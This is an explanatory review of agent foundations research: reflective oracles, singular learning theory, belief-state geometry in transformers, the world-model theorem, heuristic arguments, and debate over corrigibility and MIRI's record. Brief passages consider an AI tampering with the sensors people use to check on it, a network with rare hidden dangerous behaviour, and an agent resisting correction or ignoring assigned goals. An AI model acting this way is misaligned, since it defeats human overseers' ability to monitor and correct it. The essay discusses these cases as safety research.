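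Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) used these oracles to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. A 2016 conference paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had come close, but neither its formulation nor its proof was quite correct. The new set of strategies includes every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the set. Earlier impossibility theorems do not apply to it because it contains strategies that must randomise and that no deterministic strategy in the set can replace.

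Wyeth and colleagues proved that when Bayesian players with such beliefs repeatedly play a game whose rules they know, they come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by being the only one to change strategy. The result extends to players who know neither the rules nor that other players exist, provided they explore enough. They can explore by picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acting for a while as if it were true.

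Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that approach the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a usable algorithm. It also requires all the players to use the same oracle, and there are many. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

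An agent that uses the oracle only to predict itself and its surroundings needs less. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) came from a project mentored by Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar of AIXI Labs. It considers a sequence of bits in which every even bit repeats the one before and the odd bits follow no computable rule. The usual idealised predictor, which AIXI also relies on, can fail to learn this simple pattern. Kusum proved that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns it. More generally, if a computable hypothesis gives only a range for each bit's probability, and the true probabilities stay within those ranges, the predictions almost surely approach the ranges. This result resembles infra-Bayesianism's use of incomplete hypotheses, but it covers only prediction and still needs the oracle.

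A Nash equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed, so it requires defection in a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Google that includes Hutter, drops this assumption. Its agents use a single set of hypotheses about a universe that contains them to predict both their own actions and what they will observe. An agent's choice is then evidence about what similar agents will do, and it can cooperate with its copy because it expects the copy to do the same.

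They proved that this link between agents follows from a preference for simple hypotheses. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so under a prior that gives more weight to short descriptions, an agent's own behaviour is evidence about its environment. If the agents' priors contain a grain of truth, which reflective oracles again provide, their play converges to an equilibrium in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs.

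Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agents never take, because experience corrects only predictions about what happens. The agents also reason evidentially, so Levinstein and Soares's termite letter seems to be a problem for them too. To refuse to pay, an agent would have to distinguish termites, which merely correlate with its choice, from a copy whose choice depends on the same procedure as its own.

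## Which theories make testable claims about trained neural networks?

Critics often complain that agent foundations studies idealised minds and never connects them to real systems. Some researchers in the field reply that they want a theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current AI, and the critics ask to see those predictions. The infra-Bayesian experiments don't settle the argument because they used a program built from the theory rather than a network that had learned its own methods.

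Four other mathematical programmes come closer to making testable claims about trained networks. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics grew out of statistics and physics, and share only some of agent foundations' aims. A recent theorem about world models and a proposal for formalising heuristic arguments have stronger links to MIRI's questions and to people who worked on them.

### Singular learning theory

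Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for statistical models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are models of this kind, and their parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The theory's central quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters near a particular solution.

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks as ε shrinks. The volume shrinks roughly like ε<sup>λ</sup>. If there is only one parameter, *w*, and the loss is *w*², the settings within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ is 1/4, and if the parameter has no effect on the loss, λ is 0. A low coefficient means that much of the network could change without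 making its predictions worse.

The theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will learn in stages. After *n* examples, it favours solutions with a low value of *n* times the average loss plus λ log *n*. Suppose a simple solution has a λ of 10, and a more complicated one has a λ of 50 but an average loss that is lower by 0.01. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 43,000 examples, then switches abruptly to the complicated one.

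Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in two small transformers. One, with about 3 million parameters, learned to predict text. The other, with about 50,000, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They estimated the coefficient throughout training by randomly perturbing the parameters and measuring how much the loss rose. They treated plateaus in the estimate as boundaries between stages, then checked what each network had learned in each stage.

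| Stage | Text model | Linear-rule model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts each token from the one before (to step 900) | Makes the best guess that ignores the examples (to step 1,000) |
| 2 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens (to 6,500) | Learns to use the examples (to 40,000) |
| 3 | Builds the first half of an induction circuit (to 8,500) | Gets worse at handling unusually large inputs (to 126,000) |
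| 4 | Completes the circuit (to 17,000) | Continues to get worse at this (to 320,000) |
| 5 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

An induction circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the training from different random starting points. In the linear-rule model, standard measures of the loss's curvature did not show the same clear boundaries.

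However, the theory did not predict what the networks would learn. The researchers found the boundaries first and then searched for changes to match them, which makes a match easier to find. They also could not fully explain why the coefficient fell during some stages, since in the theory's usual examples it rises as the learner moves to more complicated solutions.

A more basic objection is that the theory describes Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent. A Bayesian learner weighs every possible parameter setting against the data, while gradient descent follows one path through those settings. The theory's stages also depend on the number of examples seen, but the experiment tracked the number of training steps. Hoogland and colleagues called the connection an analogy and cited earlier work in which small networks went through similar sudden transitions under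 both kinds of learning.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) assume that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour, which they describe as a hypothesis, not a theorem. Both work at Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. They tested the assumption by using the theory to decide how to change the training data. They measured how each part of a network would respond to slightly more of a given kind of data, then worked backwards from the response they wanted. In a text model with 3 million parameters, giving some tokens more weight made the induction circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

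Wang and Murfet's second experiment used strings of brackets. Two rules classified all the training examples correctly. One checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They disagree about strings such as "())(", which has two of each in the wrong order. According to the theory, when two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet calculated which examples would raise the coefficient of the rule they didn't want, and retraining with more suitable data changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule.

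This is better evidence than finding stages after the fact, because the intervention came from the theory. It also addresses which rule a network will learn when several fit the training data, a question that matters for alignment. But the most useful examples were strings that were almost nested or almost equal in number, and a researcher trying to distinguish the two rules might have picked similar ones without the theory.

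The evidence from larger networks is mixed. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, at 154 points in its training. To find the components that help it match brackets, they interfered with components and watched how its predictions changed. They then checked whether the shape of the loss around a component changed when the component became more or less important.

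Changes in curvature partly tracked changes in importance, with a median correlation of 0.51, but most of this reflected a trend across the whole model. A measure closer to the learning coefficient was more specific to each component. It tracked changes in importance across components in general, but not the growth of a bracket-matching component that had already formed.

Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating the coefficient in models of this size. The standard settings randomly perturb each parameter by several times its own magnitude, which changes the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer describes the solution the model has learned. If the perturbations are small enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate depends almost entirely on the researchers' choice of perturbation rather than on the model.

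Other researchers have applied the theory's measures to models with up to 9 billion parameters, but they had no independent account of what the models' components do. AISI lists as an open question whether the coefficient can predict when a model will gain a capability or become less honest.

### Computational mechanics

Computational mechanics began as a way to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces the field's central idea to a 1989 paper by James Crutchfield and Karl Young, and notes that reinforcement learning researchers arrived at the same idea by another route. Computational mechanics therefore doesn't descend from agent foundations, but it does describe an ideal reasoner, and its recent applications to AI share some funders with agent foundations, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

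The theory applies to data from a process whose current state is hidden. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point has to work out which of the three steps comes next. If they see two 1s in a row, the second must have been the random digit, so the next digit will be 0. The probabilities an observer gives to the hidden states are called a belief state, and an ideal predictor updates them after every digit.

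Two belief states can imply the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for later ones. An observer who has seen nothing gives 0 and 1 equal chances, and so does one who has seen 1 and then 0. But if the next digit is 0, the second observer becomes certain that a 1 will follow, while the first gives it a probability of two thirds. A good predictor therefore has to store more information than it needs for its next prediction.

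Shai and colleagues predicted that transformers would represent belief states, even when trained only to predict the next token. They tested this on a process with three hidden states, where each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one hidden state. The ideal predictor's belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The network had four layers and roughly 140,000 parameters, and its internal activity at each position in the input was a list of 64 numbers. A linear map from these numbers to the triangle revealed the same fractal. When the researchers shuffled the belief states before fitting the map, the pattern collapsed to a single point.

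In another process, every third digit records whether the two random digits before it differ. The process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next prediction. Distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in the next prediction explained 31%. The network represented more information than the next prediction required, spread across several layers.

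The theory implies that a good predictor needs this information, but not that a linear map can recover it. Someone had built a transformer by hand that solves the second task without representing the belief states linearly, so finding that trained networks do represent them linearly was a discovery. The 2024 experiments didn't show that the network uses the belief states, and they tested only processes with three to five hidden states. Representing the belief states for natural language would require far more dimensions than a network has, so a language model could store only a compressed version of them.

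In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six ordinary language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state processes. They had designed 30 of the processes themselves, so the models were unlikely to have seen those in training. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From then on, a linear map at the best layer explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief states.

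They also tested whether the models use this information. When they replaced the belief state in a model's activity with a different one, the model's predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied, and were often about as accurate as the unaltered model's. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. It is still unclear whether the models use the part of a belief state that matters only for later predictions.

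The models predicted less well than an ideal predictor would. The 9-billion-parameter model typically did about as well as a method that looks only at the last three to five letters, even though its internal activity contained more information than those letters provide. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well. The results were weaker for the smallest model.

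Belief states are harder to find when nobody knows the process that produced the data. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for them in large pretrained language models. A group of features can form a triangle just by covering different ranges of one variable, so the shape alone is weak evidence of belief states. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. The theory works well in large networks when researchers supply the hidden process, but there is little evidence yet that it can reveal what a model believes about the world.

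### The world-model theorem

The good regulator theorem (1970) is often cited as proof that anything good at controlling its surroundings must contain a model of them, but Wentworth and others have pointed out that the "model" in the theorem could be a rule that takes the same action in every situation. Richens, Abel and colleagues cite Wentworth's discussion and prove a stronger result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They work at Google DeepMind and use the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, so their theorem did not come from MIRI's programme, but it answers a question that agent foundations researchers had also worked on.

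The theorem concerns an agent in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe and reach. The agent can be given any sequence of steps as a goal, or a choice between such sequences. If it succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent, the probabilities that govern its world can be worked out from how it responds to different goals.

The proof is a procedure for doing this. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time, and the agent must press it ten times. The agent can aim for at most *r* openings or for more than *r*, and its first action shows which it has chosen. When *r* is 2, a perfect agent aims for more than two openings, which has a 62% chance. When *r* is 3, it switches to aiming for at most three, which has a 65% chance. The switch at 3 out of 10 shows that the door opens about 30% of the time.

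Longer goals give more precise answers. If the true probability is *p*, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, and goals have up to *n* steps, the error is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *p* is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0068 for goals of 10,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can learn these probabilities from an agent that is only good at single-step goals, so an agent needs a world model to plan ahead but not to choose the best immediate move.

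The theorem applies to agents of any design, including neural networks. The experiment was much narrower, using an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to achieve longer goals, the error fell at about the rate the theorem gives.

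*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything. It also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed. Cifuentes belongs to Dovetail, so this follow-up does come from agent foundations.

The version for hidden worlds is weaker than it sounds. Its goals refer to states the agent may be unable to see, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. Acting at random after the first action is optimal for the goals used in the proof. Cifuentes notes that the agent might not need to know the underlying world at all if goals referred only to what it can observe, and that the theorem might fail if speed mattered.

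Richens and colleagues hope their result will help with safety, because people could extract a capable agent's model and use it to check the agent's plans. But the extracted model might miss a rare disaster entirely. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the error with goals of 101 steps could be as large as 0.47%. The procedure also assumes that the agent tries to achieve whatever goal it is given. An agent with its own aims might not, and people would most want to check such agents.

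### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, wants to explain behaviour that nobody can prove anything about. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the common mathematical habit of treating two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them.

To estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do, number theorists start by treating the two numbers' chances of being prime as independent. Near a large number *x*, about one number in log *x* is prime, which gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs below a million. But the numbers are connected, since if one is odd, so is the other. Correcting for this and for similar connections involving 3, 5 and the other primes raises the estimate to about 8,250. The true count is 8,169, so the estimate is close even without a proof.

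Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that revises its estimate as it receives more arguments of this kind. It should incorporate sound arguments without letting spurious ones distort its estimate. Their main open problem is whether such a procedure exists, and they describe a simple version that fails.

They discuss machine learning as a possible application. Suppose a network behaves dangerously only when two of its internal units are active together, and each is active on one input in 1,000. If the units are independent, the dangerous behaviour occurs once in a million inputs, and there is a 37% chance that a million random tests would miss it. If the same feature of the input activates both units, it could occur as often as once in 1,000 inputs. An estimator that found this connection in the network's structure could give a warning before the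 behaviour appeared in a test.

This proposal is the most closely related to MIRI's problem of logical uncertainty, since both call for reasonable estimates before anyone has a proof. Christiano also worked on several of the results about programs that reason about each other. But the 2022 paper poses a problem and makes no prediction about a particular network. A good test would be to estimate from a network's parameters alone how often it behaves in some way, then run it on many inputs and compare.

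Kosoy's criticism that Christiano treats proof as the model for reasoning seems to apply here too. A heuristic argument is less certain than a proof, but someone still has to supply it and the estimator has to assess it. If explaining a network requires concepts that people can acquire only through long experience, finding the right arguments may be the hardest part, and even a perfectly reliable estimator could have few useful arguments to assess.

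### How far do they answer the complaint?

Computational mechanics is the best example of a theory of ideal reasoners that describes real networks. It starts with a perfect predictor, and researchers used it to predict what they would find inside language models that nobody had designed to match it. The models are imperfect predictors, but the theory still described part of what they do. This is evidence that agent foundations could use the same method.

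The complaint is still largely right about what MIRI's programme has achieved so far. The two theories with evidence from models of a billion parameters or more concern learning and prediction, and both came from outside the field. The result about agents that pursue goals has been tested only in a tiny artificial world. None of these experiments examines how a network reasons about its own choices, whether it would accept correction, or whether its goals would survive a change in its understanding of the world.

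## Are these groups solving MIRI's problems or easier ones?

Mathematicians often approach a hard problem by solving a simpler one first. This goes wrong when the simpler problem leaves out whatever made the original hard. It helps to ask whether the simpler problem keeps the feature that blocked progress on the original, and whether solving it would also solve the original, or at least a definite part of it.

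To show how solving an easier problem can fail, Kosoy gave Petillo the extreme example of a program that does nothing. It is perfectly safe, so anyone who wants only a safe AI can write one today. She thinks the real task is to build an aligned AI powerful enough to defend people against dangerous ones.

Soares described an easier problem that retains the difficulty he considers central, which is keeping an AI pointed at a chosen goal while its abilities grow far beyond its training. The task is to build an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This doesn't require corrigibility, and diamond is a much simpler concept than truth or human welfare. Nobody wants such an AI, but he thinks that knowing how to build one reliably would be an enormous advance.

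The table applies both questions to the six problems on MIRI's list.

| MIRI's problem | Who works on it | Main result | What made it provable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning without realizability | Kosoy and colleagues | Low regret with incomplete hypotheses | One hypothesis is true as far as it goes, and no mistake is permanent | Same problem, partly solved |
| 2. Logical uncertainty | MIRI's former team, Kosoy | Logical induction | The guarantees have no useful time limit | Same problem, solved only in the limit |
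| 3. Decisions among predictors | University researchers, Kosoy | Agents learn which choice pays, and programs cooperate | The choice repeats, or players can read each other's programs | Easier substitute |
| 4. Trust in a successor | Demski, Hsia and Rapoport | Basic conditions for approving of a successor | Agents reason with probabilities instead of proofs | Fair replacement, at an early stage |
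| 5. Corrigibility | Kosoy, who pursues value learning instead | None yet, only an informal proposal | Nothing proved; the proposal assumes people have goals an AI can infer | Different problem |
| 6. Ontology identification | Wentworth and Lorell, Eisenstat | Natural concepts translate between minds | Both minds make the same predictions about the same observations | Same problem, partly solved |

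Logical induction directly addresses the original obstacle, and MIRI had asked only for a method that a computer could carry out in principle. But MIRI also wanted to use it in learning and decision-making. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy objects that a logical inductor neither chooses which programs to run, since theorems arrive in a fixed order, nor uses what it learns to improve how it learns. Kosoy intends metacognitive agents to do both.

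The work on decisions most clearly replaces MIRI's problem with an easier one. MIRI wanted a rule for working out what would follow if a program did something it doesn't actually do. An agent that learns from repeated trials never has to work this out, and neither does a person choosing which program to submit to a game. Solving those two cases would not show how an agent should act the first time it meets a predictor.

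The repeated version still isn't trivial. Aryal and colleagues cite Bell and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that an ordinary reinforcement learner whose rewards depend on its policy can settle only on a policy it has no reason to abandon once others have predicted it. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem isn't such a policy, because an agent predicted to take one box could gain $1,000 by taking both.

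Demski, Hsia and Rapoport give up less by changing the problem of trust, because practical AI systems mostly don't rely on formal proof. Their version of the problem still includes the difficulty of judging a successor too capable to predict in detail.

### Learning where mistakes can be permanent

In a 2022 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy said that she and her collaborators developed infra-Bayesianism to solve non-realizability, which is MIRI's first problem. Learning theorists usually respond to this problem by making no assumptions about the environment and asking the learner to do nearly as well as the best strategy in some class. Kosoy and Pathak report that this is often computationally intractable even in simple kinds of learning, and that in reinforcement learning it usually takes too much data. Infra-Bayesianism uses a lower benchmark, but it does not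 avoid the difficulty that blocked MIRI, because the world can still be far more complicated than any model the agent holds.

The assumption that no mistake is permanent is more troubling. Kosoy points out that it is especially hard to satisfy when other agents are present, because they have memories. This matters because other agents were one of the main reasons for giving up realizability. In the bandit problems, nature's response can depend on everything the agent has done, but the same guarantee is available in every round. That isn't true with a partner who stops cooperating for good after one betrayal. The theory can include such a partner only by guaranteeing the agent less from the start, as if the betrayal might already have happened.

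MIRI did not mention traps when it stated the problem, so the regret theorems count as progress on it. They do not cover Yudkowsky's main worry, a first mistake that nobody survives. Kosoy suggests starting from known safe actions, but notes that an agent with a rich set of hypotheses could discover new safe actions only approximately.

Substitution also explains a disagreement about Kalai and Lehrer's grain-of-truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues solved a version of it using reflective oracles, but Kosoy and Pathak describe the general problem as still open. The solution requires every player to consult the same oracle. Kosoy argues that this amounts to designing all the agents together in advance, which rival developers would have no reason to do.

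### Finding a concept and aiming an AI at it

MIRI's diamond-maximising agent already had a goal, and the difficulty was finding what that goal referred to in a new model of the world. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem keeps that difficulty, since it involves two minds and neither needs to know which concepts the other uses.

Developers can't write a goal directly into a neural network. They train the network and hope it acquires the goal they intended. Soares therefore called identifying an AI's concepts, in a way that survives changes to its ontology, "step one" in the larger challenge of directing its motivations at one of them. Natural latents count as work on MIRI's sixth problem, but even a complete solution to that problem wouldn't give a trained network the intended goal.

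One commenter on Soares's essay doubted that understanding natural abstractions well would be enough to interpret part of an AI's mind. The commenter argued that people would also need to know what format the AI uses to represent each abstraction, and expected many formats to be equally natural.

The target may also involve many concepts. Soares gives the example of an AI that answers its operators truthfully. Its goal would depend on which of its actions count as communicating, what the operators believe, and when a simplified translation of an alien concept becomes manipulation. A developer would have to find all of these concepts in the AI's model and combine them correctly.

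### Learning values in place of corrigibility

Kosoy considers corrigibility "a not especially natural concept", and therefore hard to formalise and build. She proposes instead that an AI is aligned if it maximises the user's expected utility, as judged by the user's own beliefs. The AI can still act on better knowledge than the user has, because it can begin with the user's beliefs and then gather far more evidence. A rational user choosing which AI to run would want one that did so.

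Kosoy's problem leaves out the requirement that blocked MIRI, which was that an agent accept correction even when its goal is wrong. Solving Kosoy's problem would not produce a corrigible agent, but it would remove much of the need for one.

Kosoy openly pursues a different goal, but her approach gives up corrigibility as a safeguard. She notes that a provably secure protocol cannot protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Corrigibility would be most valuable in a case like that, where the proof is correct but one of its assumptions is false. Kosoy thinks some weak forms of corrigibility may be feasible, including a "Hippocratic" principle of doing no harm, so her agenda might recover part of that safeguard.

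Corrigibility also has an easier substitute. In the discussion of Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), Donald Hobson remarked that an empty Python terminal is in a sense already a corrigible AI, because it does whatever its user types. He felt this missed something but found it hard to say what. By MIRI's definition, the missing part is a goal, without which the terminal has no reason to resist correction.

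### When is it right to change the problem?

Every theorem about agents leaves something out, and it matters whether later work can add it back. Kosoy hopes to do this by studying Physicalist Superimitation in increasingly realistic models. The early models might assume only that the AI is computable, or not even that. Later ones would limit the AI's memory, then its running time, to a polynomial in the length of its hypotheses. Eventually the assumptions might be realistic enough for a world in which everyone stopped making AI more capable and took 100 years to build an aligned system.

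The bandit research has already moved from proofs that ignored computing time to an efficient algorithm for a special case. Kosoy and Pathak call their work "a small step" towards the learners needed for alignment, and their hardness results help show how far the special case is from the general one.

Some assumptions cannot be weakened like this. Another commenter on Soares's essay had designed an agent and proved that, with one parameter set high enough, it would not try to kill everyone and would eventually at least match human intelligence. The proof assumes realizability, the agent is intractable, and training it might take an enormously long time. The commenter called these "computer science problems, not philosophy problems". That is fair for the agent's running time, which better algorithms might reduce, but they would not make realizability true, so the proof leaves MIRI's first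 problem unsolved.

People may also have good reason to work on something else when nobody can state the hard problem clearly. After Soares criticised a proposal to make AI systems truthful, one of its co-authors replied that it was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. The co-author found that part "slippery" and thought that research that tackled it too early might miss the point. They preferred to build up related knowledge and return to the central problem from time to time. This resembles the "rising sea" approach of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who liked to build theory around a problem until he could solve it.

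Kosoy offers a broader justification, arguing that any fundamental question about intelligent agency matters for alignment. She reasons that an AI lacking some aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity, while an AI that has it without anyone understanding why is probably misaligned. This argument supports every open question about agency equally, so it can justify a research programme but doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular theorem has brought a solution closer.

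### How Soares and Wentworth judge the field

In his essay, Soares asks whether a proposal would address the hard problem if it succeeded on its own terms, which is close to the second question of the test. Wentworth's work on natural abstraction met this standard, and Soares welcomed it as an attempt to attack "the actual problem". He also counted Kosoy and Garrabrant among those trying to tackle the hard problems.

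Soares's tally of the approaches he discussed was less encouraging:

| Number of approaches | Soares's rating |
|---|---|
| About 3, all supported by MIRI | Attack part of the hard problem, but the parts are too small and progress is too slow to help much |
| 1 or 2, natural abstraction and perhaps very ambitious interpretability | Could help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations |
| About 2 | Might make AI slightly safer if other research solved the core problem |
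| At least 9 | Assume the key problems away or hope to avoid them |

He did not believe the natural abstraction hypothesis in the form Wentworth's plan requires. He thought the plan was slightly less likely to succeed than interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, and gave both a very low chance.

These are informed opinions, but Soares was judging a group his own organisation had helped choose. He acknowledged that MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, most of the researchers whose work met his standard. He also wrote most of the essay as imaginary conversations, did not check most of them with the people concerned, and warned that he had been especially brief about Kosoy and Garrabrant.

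Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) is harsher about everyone else. He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice looks for a way to make an AI reveal what it knows, correctly concludes after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge their answers. He gets modest results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up this way with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter.

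Wentworth also thinks that researchers flinch from hard problems. Someone working on Alice's problem may realise that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, leaving no sign that anything is wrong. Seeing no way to begin, the researcher goes back to an easier problem and justifies the choice afterwards. Wentworth says a common justification is that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption.

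That description could also apply to theorists. A theorem with a convenient assumption is a tangible result, and it could keep its author in the field just as Bob's results do. Wentworth thinks people at the ILIAD conference mostly avoid this because they can see ways to start on the core problems, and he recommends recruiting people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. But skilled people can also choose convenient assumptions, so each assumption still needs checking.

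Wentworth largely assumes that most of the field picks easy problems. He refers readers to some of his earlier posts and to Soares's essay, so his assessment and Soares's are not independent evidence. A later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation of problems people can make progress on. The reviewer also said that Wentworth had misjudged the technical background of recent trainees, and that ILIAD's own participants disagreed about the essay. Another reviewer found Wentworth's account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at a solution. If so, Altair's group and others like it may be right to study agency for its own sake, even when they cannot say which problem a result will solve.

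### Can a theory stay on course without experiments?

Altair argues that agent foundations is not quite mathematics or science, because it studies something in the real world with almost entirely mathematical methods. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that his next step should be an experiment. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and creating one as a test would be too dangerous. Existing AI models, he says, do not display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He compares his work to the theory of computation, and notes that researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

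An anonymous commenter replied to the essay that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a vast number of similar-looking models do not, and we can tell them apart only by observation. People remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. The commenter also argued that humans and current AI systems both behave like agents in some respects and not in others, and that finding out which requires data. If a theory of agency applies to neither, there is little reason to expect it to apply to the first AGI.

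The commenter also complained that the field chose its main ideas before modern language models existed. Kosoy had already argued to Petillo for working at a more general level, because today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to AGI and because a theory of how an AI learns human values has to describe humans as well as AI.

Another reader, aysja, defended pure thought by pointing to Einstein's work on simultaneity and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". Aysja added that most experiments yield nothing useful either. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them and discarded rival ideas. The critic had also quoted the AI researcher Richard Ngo's scepticism about treating intelligence like physics, but Ngo joined the discussion to say he had since changed his mind.

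Altair wrote that Alan Turing developed the theory of computation to build better computers. Two readers replied that Turing was answering a question in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and Altair conceded that he was not very confident of his version. The correction partly helps his case, because a theory developed without experiments turned out to describe real machines very well. But Turing had a precise question to answer, while Altair is still looking for the right definitions.

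Mateusz Bagiński, who was sympathetic to the essay, suggested that agents might turn out to be more like living things than like computers. Biologists had measured how an animal's metabolic rate rises with its size, a pattern called Kleiber's law, before Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the structure of the networks that carry resources around the body. In a field like that, theorists learn from observations what they need to explain.

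Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test because its distinctive effects occur at energies far beyond their reach. Altair replied that he wants a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He clarified that he had not meant "experiments" to cover all contact with reality, and said he worries constantly about whether his assumptions are realistic. But after a little over three years he still had no theory to test, and he said he would not be surprised if it took a few more years.

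That is a reasonable answer for a young theory, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that existing models do not display the phenomenon he studies. A theory of that phenomenon cannot make predictions about models that don't display it, and if existing models do display it, experiments on them could already help him choose between definitions.

Cole Wyeth's example of a tested prediction was that language models, without extra training, would do reasonably well at predicting sequences from the universal distribution, the prior AIXI uses. An experiment apparently confirmed this, but Wyeth called the connection to theory very loose and said he was working on a better example. The prediction is also about how systems learn, so it doesn't show whether a theory can predict which goals they will pursue.

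## How much does a small team's failure show about a problem's difficulty?

Some people treat MIRI's record as evidence that nobody will solve alignment. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable team worked on the mathematical foundations of alignment for about ten years.
2. The team solved little of what it set out to solve.
3. If the problem were tractable, the team would probably have done much better.
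4. So the problem is probably intractable.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which compares how likely MIRI was to fail if the problem is tractable with how likely it was to fail if the problem is intractable. If MIRI would almost certainly have failed either way, its failure is hardly evidence of intractability.

"Intractable" here can only mean that a solution would take far more research than anyone has done. Ten years of failure cannot show that a solution is impossible, and *AGI Ruin* doesn't claim that it is. Yudkowsky also wrote there that a time limit would endanger humanity even with unlimited safe retries, and that having only one try would endanger it even with unlimited time. The slow progress of a theory is evidence about whether people can meet the time limit, but not direct evidence about how hard it is to succeed on the first try.

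### Christiano's objection

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) argued that Yudkowsky's confidence about the difficulty of alignment rests largely on his own experience working on it. Christiano replied that society had put very little total effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most problems that established research fields routinely solve. Yudkowsky had cited MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, but Christiano considered this little evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

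How much MIRI's failure shows about the problem's difficulty depends heavily on how good the team was. Suppose MIRI would fail at 90% of tractable problems and at every intractable one. Failure would then be only about 1.1 times as likely for an intractable problem as for a tractable one, so someone who started with even odds should end up 53% confident that the problem is intractable. If MIRI would fail at only 20% of tractable problems, the same person should end up 83% confident.

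Christiano gave no evidence for his low estimate of MIRI, and warned that he was stating most of his disagreements without argument. The comparison with established fields is also a little unfair, since their researchers inherit tested methods and MIRI had to invent its own. But he conceded to the pessimists that researchers in most fields choose problems that look just within reach, whereas people chose alignment because it was important, and nothing guarantees that it is soluble. Before anyone has tried it, one should therefore expect it to be harder than a typical research problem. Christiano concluded that we mostly don't know how hard alignment is, that it may be very hard, and that people may fail even if it is easy.

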